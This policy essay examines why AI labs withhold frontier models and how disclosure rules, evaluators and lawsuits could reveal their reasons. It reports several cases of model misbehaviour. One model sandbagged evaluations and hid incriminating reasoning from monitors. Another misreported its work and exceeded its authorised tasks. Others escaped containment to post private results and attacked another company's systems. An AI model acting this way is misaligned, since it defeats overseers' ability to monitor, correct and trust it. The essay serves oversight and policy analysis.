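The Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 off the market three days after it went on sale. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

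Anthropic had set its own condition for release, built the safeguards and judged them good enough, but the government disagreed. Officials then relied on their own judgement too. They published no condition for lifting the order, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what technical or policy changes Anthropic had made by the time access returned 18 days later. A Commerce Department letter quoted by Fortune (2026) says only that the company had worked with the government to address the risks. Newsday adds that Mythos 5 came back for a select group of American organisations that the government had approved.

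A wish to punish Anthropic does not fully explain the officials' actions, because they also acted against its largest competitor. Politics is the obvious alternative to the stated reasons because Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months before it announced Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

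### GPT-5.6

On June 24, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the meeting. In a memo the next day, Altman wrote that he hoped for a more general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. The partner preview began on June 26.

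Altman gave the reason to his own employees before the limited release. That makes it somewhat more credible than a press statement, because some of them had worked on the model and would have noticed if it wasn't ready. But he must have known that the memo might leak. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, supports the account of the government's role, reporting that officials asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. In the same week, they were clearing organisations for Mythos 5. It is simpler to suppose that the administration treated the two companies alike than that OpenAI invented a matching request.

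The condition, "if all went well", was much vaguer, as it could refer to the government's checks, OpenAI's own tests or the partners' experience. The general rollout was planned for 13 days after the preview began, so Altman's forecast was accurate, but the timing doesn't show what OpenAI was waiting for.

The main alternative explanation for the delay is OpenAI's own testing, since the company was also looking for weaknesses during those weeks. This explanation is weaker because OpenAI seems not to have wanted the delay. Altman reportedly described the staggered release as the best path to releasing the model widely as soon as possible, which suggests the company would have preferred to release it at once. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disliked the government's case-by-case approach and wanted it to write down a proper process. President Trump's executive order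 of June 2 had provided for voluntary vetting of the most powerful new models, but three weeks later the companies still didn't know what the vetting involved.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published its written rule, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, before it had Astra. Under the framework, as OpenAI summarised it in August 2026, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

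OpenAI published its warning about Astra on August 7, one day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. It also paused internal work with the model that didn't meet its new security requirements. Few companies looking for an excuse would have moved so quickly. But OpenAI had already begun to slow down after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that its staff told a security conference earlier that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved its security. Some of the delay to Astra would therefore probably have happened whatever its cyber scores were.

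On September 1 OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite Critical designation. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. The company suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and used two flaws that the test didn't include.

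In the same post, OpenAI said the safeguards were sufficient. In cyber jailbreak tests, which use tricks to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers have to catch the rest. In other tests, OpenAI tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

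OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. It had said the model needed stronger safeguards, and it announced that these were in place before releasing it. But in August it hadn't said what score would be good enough. A company that sees 91.5% and then decides that its safeguards suffice may have already had a threshold of 90% in mind, or it may have just wanted to launch. Outsiders would have needed to know the threshold in advance to tell which.

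Astra also did worse than Sol in one respect that matters for safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that it broke fewer safety rules in ordinary tests. That may have been a sound judgement, but it means that the condition for release was narrower than "safe", and readers of the August statement could not have known how much narrower.

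Government pressure is a weak alternative explanation, because a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plan to delay the model voluntarily. Publicity is a possible motive, since Axios thought this might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns, and being first could make OpenAI look good. But OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had brought great cost and delays to its research, which makes publicity a less likely motive. The best rival explanation is still the aftermath of Hugging Face, which OpenAI gave as part of its reason for the delay.

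Like Fable 5, Astra went on general release without some of its capabilities. OpenAI planned to extend its most advanced cyber functions from the first testers to defenders later, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company noted that its published scores on the new V8 test came from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not from the default version. ChatGPT subscribers would therefore get a different version from the one tested, which shows that benchmark results can overstate what buyers get even when the model is on sale.

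### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off, which according to the Associated Press (2026) was between the model's greater persistence in finishing tasks and its unauthorised behaviour.

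This looks like ordinary pre-release testing that produced a bad result. The tests came before the decision, and OpenAI was already measuring faults of this kind. In early September it reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and it released Astra. Later that month it found that GPT-6.1 was worse than Astra at much the same thing, and held GPT-6.1 back. OpenAI never published its standard for release, but the two decisions are at least consistent with each other.

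Outsiders learned of the planned launch and its cancellation at about the same time, so they can't easily confirm that October was ever a firm date. If GPT-6.1 still needed work in late September, OpenAI's second training pause alone could have made an October launch difficult.

The timing was politically convenient but awkward for marketing. The Associated Press points out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were under pressure to take responsibility for their models. Holding back a model was a good way to look responsible, and OpenAI gave up fairly little by doing so, since it already had a new flagship on sale. But the next day was also OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it has previously unveiled new products. A company seeking good publicity would probably not choose that week to admit that its next model misleads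 users about its own work.

News reports differ on what OpenAI decided. The Associated Press reported a delay, while Rai wrote that the company had shelved its plans. If OpenAI was still correcting the faults and meant to release the model afterwards, GPT-6.1 was in pre-release testing. If OpenAI had stopped working towards a release, a genuine test had led it to withhold the model, which it had not set out to do.

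A developer that cancels a version can still keep its pretrained base model and train it again, because deception and overstepping are faults of behaviour, which post-training can change. OpenAI's perplexity figures from November include a GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that work on the series continued, but they don't show whether the newer version used the cancelled version's base. If it did, it may have most of the capability that OpenAI held back in September.

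OpenAI went further with the unnamed model that took part in the Hugging Face attack and deactivated it, Fortune reports. Even the company's own researchers can't use a deactivated model, so deactivation is hard to explain as an attempt to keep an advantage over rivals. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-6.1 remained in internal use, which would best distinguish the two cases.

### Comparing the answers

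Most of these cases do better on timing than a sceptic might expect. They are weakest on the conditions for release, because the companies usually judged for themselves whether they had met those conditions, using unpublished standards.

If a company sets a vague condition for releasing a model and then releases it soon after, that is good evidence that the company wasn't keeping the model for itself. It is much weaker evidence that the company had solved the problem it was waiting to solve, because a company that wants revenue is tempted to declare its safeguards adequate too early. British government researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours, and the Commerce Department withdrew the model within days.

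The table separates models from capabilities where a developer sold one and held back the other.

| Case | Was the reason given before the decision? | Was there a condition for release? | Did release follow? | Best alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | On the same day | No, only a promise to review the policy | Yes, in stages over nine months | Publicity, and later the existence of a copy |
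| Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, in the leaked drafts | Yes, better cyber safeguards | Not for this version, but for Fable 5 after nine weeks | Serving cost, for part of the delay |
| Cyber abilities of Fable 5 | Yes, from April | Partly, vetting of users with no timeline | Only for approved partners, as Mythos 5 | None that fits well |
| Fable 5's block on AI development | Yes, in the February risk report | No | No | Commercial advantage |
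| Government order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | On the same day, without details | None published | Yes for Fable 5, after 18 days; partly for Mythos 5 | Political dispute |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes, to staff two days earlier | Only that all should go well | Yes, with general release planned after 13 days | OpenAI's own testing |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, under an existing rule, though a slowdown had already begun | Yes, sufficient safeguards, with no published score | Yes, after 27 days | Delays after the Hugging Face attack |
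| Strongest cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra | Yes, two days before launch | Partly, testers first and then defenders | Only for testers at launch | None that fits well |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests came first, but the public heard of the plan and the cancellation together | Yes, an unpublished standard of behaviour | No, OpenAI cancelled the October launch | The September training pause, or politics |

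## What labs must disclose, and who can check it

A large AI developer in California that makes heavy use of an unreleased model must send the state a summary of the risks every three months. It doesn't have to explain why the model is unreleased, and the public never sees the summary. The rules in New York and Europe have much the same limits. Lawmakers wrote all these rules to prevent disasters, so anything they reveal about a lab's motives is incidental.

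### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and its main provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The law applies to any developer, even one that sells nothing, that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), including those used in later fine-tuning.

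Kwon and Casper list the most relevant duties, which apply only to large developers, defined by the law as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it must also send state regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The public report on an individual model is due only before the developer gives outsiders access, so the law doesn't require one for a model that stays inside the lab.

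Both thresholds leave gaps for withheld models. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance of killing or seriously injuring 50 or more people or causing over $1 billion in damage. If a lab withheld a fairly harmless model just to stay ahead of its rivals, it would have little to put in its summary. An independent lab that sold nothing would have no revenue, so it would owe the state no summaries, however strong its model was.

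New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions on internal use, but it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Large developers must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew every two years, so the state will at least know which companies to ask. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Kwon and Casper described the act in January 2026, and some details may have changed since. In April, the legal publisher Mondaq reported that New York had finalised the act and that it would take effect on January 1, 2027, so the quarterly summaries have yet to begin.

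Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, is the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor with access to internal documents could easily come across a lab's reasons for holding a model back, but one hired to check safety has no particular reason to look for them or publish them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as being about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A commercial decision not to sell a model doesn't fit easily under any of these.

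### The European code of practice

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. A code of practice published a few weeks earlier sets out how its signatories should comply. Measure 7.1 is the part of the code most relevant to withholding. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, a developer's report on a model must cover its past and expected uses, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A lab that had spent eight months using a model to build its successor would have to report this, and a truthful account of the first model's expected uses would nearly reveal whether the lab planned to sell it.

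According to Kwon and Casper, the detailed report is due when a company places the model on the market, so a lab would not describe a model's internal use until about the time it released the model. Before then, regulators mainly get the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures only in general terms.

The report is arguably due earlier. Under Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would come under the Act this way, because a lab has to connect a model to its tools and infrastructure before staff can do much with it. If they are right, the detailed report should arguably be due as well, which seems to conflict with their statement that regulators see only the framework. They also note that the relevant boundaries are untested.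 The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they don't think this covers using AI to speed up the development of commercial models.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who reads it | Does it cover a model used only inside the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 report on a model | Frontier developers | Before outsiders get access | The public | No |
| SB 53 safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed yearly, with changes published within 30 days | The public | In general terms |
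| SB 53 summary of internal-use risks | Large frontier developers | Every quarter | State regulators | Yes |
| RAISE Act versions of these | Developers active in New York | Similar, from 2027 | The same split | The same |
| EU safety framework | Signatories of the code | Not tied to a release | European regulators | In general terms |
| EU model report, with Measure 7.1 | Signatories of the code | When the model is placed on the market | European regulators | Unclear |

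### What the laws miss

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in these rules. One is that neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so it isn't clear whether the word refers to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A lab could let hundreds of engineers work with a model every day and still call this use an experiment.

Another gap comes from rules written for finished products. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable. But the company decides which changes are big enough to disclose, and it can treat each small one as immaterial. The next quarterly summary will describe the model as it is by then.

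Regulators also can't ask about a model they don't know exists. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the department would still need to know whom to ask and for what, and it could block a non-compliant model only once the model left the developer's custody. The state laws partly avoid this problem by requiring companies to report without being asked. However, the companies send summaries rather than test data, and neither state has an independent way to check those summaries.

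A more basic problem is that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, although the models involved belonged to a Californian company and attacked another company's systems (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake. Newsom had signed the bill after vetoing a broader one, SB 1047.

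Newsom responded with an executive order on September 18, 2026. He asked a group of experts to consider, among other changes, adding loss-of-control incidents to the legal definition of a critical safety incident, having independent verifiers work on site at the labs, and having them check the risk assessments that companies file (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). The experts' recommendations, which are still proposals, came out on November 18. They would require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and would let the state order a dangerous model to be shut down (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance well beyond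 the state.

If independent testers examined models throughout training, someone outside the company would know when a model had passed its tests. That would be a big improvement, because at present only the lab knows. But proposals for such testing would not require a lab to explain why it withheld a model that passed.

No rule described here requires a lab to explain why it has not released a model. California comes closest by requiring large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively, which should leave a written record of at least some decisions. The quarterly summaries could also help if they identify individual models, because a regulator who saw the same model in three consecutive summaries would know how long staff had been relying on it. Outsiders have to guess how long from leaks and launch documents.

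### Anthropic's risk reports

The best public information about internal models comes from documents that no law requires in their present form. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which it can change, and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents.

Anthropic already counted internal-only models in its February report, but that made little difference then because its strongest model was for sale. By August the company had Model 2, so the same practice gave the public new information.

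The reports can be months behind. If Anthropic took the full six months it allows itself and kept the August edition's one-month delay, a model that staff began using the day after a cut-off date would first appear in a report seven months later. Even on the faster three-month schedule, the wait would be four months. Many models go from first internal use to general release in less time than that, so a risk report may describe a model as internal when customers already have it, or miss its internal period.

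Anthropic also removed an entire appendix, including its title, from the February report. Some redactions are easy to defend, such as details of how the company protects its model weights. But readers can't judge whether removing an appendix was reasonable if they don't know its subject. METR's access to unredacted material matters because an outside reviewer with the full text can at least say whether the redactions change the conclusions.

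Later editions of the report could directly explain why a model has not been released. Anthropic said in February that they would look back on its key decisions, and the report already has a heading for decisions on AI development and deployment. If that section included a few sentences on each strong model that stayed internal, with the date of the decision and the reason, outsiders would learn more than they do from any of the laws.

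### OpenAI's disclosures and its November requirements

OpenAI has no regular equivalent of the risk report, and tends to publish after something has gone wrong. On July 20, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that staff had been using an unreleased model built for very long tasks, and that it had failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, then restored limited access for staff. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* identifies the model as the one that had made news in May for its mathematics. In one of the failures, the model ignored an instruction to keep some benchmark results private, broke out onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

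This kind of disclosure makes testing believable because it describes the fault, the repair and the result. But it doesn't show whether OpenAI meant to sell the model, since OpenAI repaired it for its own staff, and a company would want to fix those faults either way.

On September 28 OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a "safety case", a complete, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because new abilities appear unpredictably as models get stronger.

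OpenAI's requirements of November 18 build on this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI confines models to sealed environments. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, training environments for frontier models no longer connect to the live internet, and a central "control room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. During internal deployment, employees may give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring. According to unwire.hk, the company now also assesses safety risks at different stages of development.

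A staged process could help outsiders a lot if OpenAI published the date and outcome of each stage. If a model passed the internal deployment stage in March but was still failing its release tests in June, outsiders would know it was still in testing. Testing would not explain why a model that had passed both stages was still unreleased in December. But the requirements concern safety, and passing a review doesn't commit OpenAI to releasing the model.

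OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match SB 53 and the European code, and describes some of them as stricter than the law requires. A company can drop such stricter practices without breaking the law.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with this access could probably find out why a model had not been released by reading a few internal discussions.

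OpenAI partly kept its promise on November 16, when it signed agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, sets out the terms in detail. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help monitor and debug training runs, mostly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

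ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering outsiders model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on the evaluation. This is far more access than they had before. OpenAI links the programme to the White House accord that AI companies signed in September, which included independent assessment of their safety controls.

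The evaluators still have less access than employees do. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which reposts an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

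The publication terms are mixed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is a good term because the refusal would otherwise stay private.

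Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public, which is the most damaging restriction for anyone trying to learn about withheld models. Its second assessment, planned for about eight weeks in early 2027, is more promising because it should include information on how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions. None of the four current assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

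Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

It is less clear how far Anthropic has kept its own promise. METR's 11-week investigation let outsiders examine internal data, but investigating one subject is not the same as having a permanent evaluator with an employee's access.

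### Fifteen things a lab could disclose

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a list of what developers should disclose about models that do important work inside the lab. They wrote it to help outsiders judge safety, not to detect withholding. The right-hand column gives an assessment of how much each item would help with that second purpose.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Would it help to tell testing from withholding? |
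|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the internal model relates to public ones, for example as a distilled version | Somewhat, since the public may already have most of its abilities |
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research | Somewhat, by showing whether there is much to withhold |
| Capabilities | Share of the lab's internal inference that runs on such models | Only if the lab counts unreleased models separately |
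| Capabilities | Broad differences in ability from public models | A lot, because this is the public-internal gap |
| Usage | The kinds of tasks the models do | Somewhat, since routine work suggests a working model |
| Usage | How long they run without human steering | A little |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews, and how | No |
| Safety measures | Monitoring, controls and other protections | A little |
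| Safety measures | How the developer has tried to defeat those protections | A little |
| Safety measures | Scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model | A lot, because a bad score is a reason not to release |
| Governance | Forbidden uses | A little |
| Governance | Rules for employees and ways to report incidents | No |
| Governance | Worrying behaviours the developer watches for, and its planned responses | Somewhat, if a response affects release |
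| Governance | How it reviews and updates its practices | No |
| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are | Somewhat, since wide access suggests more than an experiment |

The item on inference needs careful interpretation because it also counts publicly sold models that staff use for research. A lab that did all its coding with its public model would therefore report a very high share even if it were withholding nothing. OpenAI has already published a similar figure. Transformer reports that the company increased the share of its computing used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Without a starting point, that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

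The answers would be most useful in combination. Suppose a lab disclosed that a model was well ahead of its public ones, scored well on the alignment tests, and had done much of the company's coding for six months. It would then be hard to believe that ordinary testing explained the delay. But the lab might still be short of chips, or the model might be exploratory and nobody had thought of selling it. Nothing on the list would distinguish these explanations from a decision to stay ahead of rivals.

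A lab could fill much of that gap by answering three more questions. Is anyone working to release this model? What has to happen before it is released? When did managers last consider releasing it, and what did they decide? The answers would fit in a paragraph and need not reveal how the model works.

### Whistleblowers, letters and lawsuits

Employees often know the answers already. SB 53 gives some of them legal protection and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response to each one. But Kwon and Casper note that the protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards critics wanted.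 Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's act.

SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an engineer who revealed that managers had shelved a finished model to preserve the company's lead. Safety may not be part of the engineer's job, and the decision wouldn't be a safety incident. This may be reasonable, since companies are allowed to keep products to themselves. But the law gives more protection to people who could expose security withholding than to people who could expose strategic withholding, so outsiders will hear more about security withholding.

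People who can't or won't use official channels go to journalists, as the sources for Mills did. The three dismissals at OpenAI are likely to discourage others. According to thezvi, the stated reason for them was inappropriate sharing of information while working with outsiders on safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that after the Axios story, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear directly from the worried employees.

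Casar had already led a letter to Anthropic on August 10 about the incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic answered two weeks later, and Casar (2026) replied on September 2 that the company had failed to answer most of the questions fully. He wrote that it hadn't said how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, whether it had told anyone, or which internal systems a compromised model could reach. It also hadn't released the logs or explained which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered. Casar asked for full answers by September 15.

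A letter from a member of Congress doesn't legally oblige a company to answer, and Anthropic could leave the hardest questions unanswered with little consequence. Casar did at least put on record exactly what the company hadn't said. His questions were about accidents, and he didn't ask why any model was unreleased. His closest question was about the current status of an internal research model involved in one incident.

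Lawsuits are slower but can force a company to hand over documents. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case reaches the stage where both sides must produce evidence, the state could obtain internal messages about the unreleased models, and some might eventually become public.

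### The objections to disclosure

Labs should have to disclose the dangers of an unreleased model because it can harm people who don't use it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point to Transformer by comparing the Hugging Face attack to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers. One could still argue that a product nobody can buy is the company's own business, and that argument is stronger for commercial plans, which hurt nobody in the same direct way.

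Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for tighter limits and cited their own recent decisions to pause testing or hold back models. If they object to disclosure rules, it is therefore likely to be over particular disclosures.

The most obvious problem with disclosure is that it can expose trade secrets. If a lab reveals that a new model comes from a new pretraining run, its rivals learn of the run long before the release, and if it reveals how it divides its computing power, they learn its research strategy. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details to regulators or auditors first and publishing them after a short delay, or publishing only broad summaries. The nuclear and drug industries also have valuable secrets, but Kwon and Casper point out that nuclear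 inspectors work on site with live data and that drug companies submit detailed trial plans to regulators before they test a drug.

Confidential reporting protects those secrets well, but only the regulator learns whether a lab is withholding a model. Delayed publication is probably the better compromise where the reason for secrecy will expire. A lab could tell the regulator in March why it was keeping a model back and publish the reason in September, when rivals would learn much less from it.

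Disclosure could also help attackers, or a misaligned model that learned how its monitors worked. This is a good reason to keep the details of safeguards out of public reports, but not to keep them from everyone. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic could presumably then fix. The reason for a delay is much less sensitive than the design of a monitor, and a lab can say that a model failed a deception test without publishing the test.

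Charnock and colleagues also worry that news of one lab moving its computing towards internal use could push others to do the same. They propose that developers share such figures privately if publishing them might speed up the race. This seems sensible, but rivals may hear about a large shift anyway, because people in the industry change jobs and talk to each other.

A lab may save hundreds of checkpoints, and requiring a report on each would overwhelm regulators with paperwork about models nobody uses. The usual solution is to require reports only for models that meet a threshold. Kwon and Casper describe two kinds. The first covers models that do work the company relies on or can reach sensitive systems. This targets the right models but depends on honest reporting. The second covers models that have used a certain amount of computing to produce answers, which is easier to verify but may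 include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. If a lab had 300 checkpoints and its staff regularly used four, either threshold should exclude nearly all of the other 296. Charnock and colleagues would also limit the testing work by requiring new benchmark scores only after a major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

A harder objection to the three extra questions about release plans is that a lab that has to give a reason will give a respectable one, such as "we are still testing", which is nearly always partly true. Kwon and Casper suggest making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent what an internal system can do or how the company uses it, and lawmakers could extend that to false statements about release plans. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a manager had lied about his motives, but they could much more easily prove that he had reported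 work towards a release when no one was assigned to it. A rule should therefore require labs to report that work as well as the reason.
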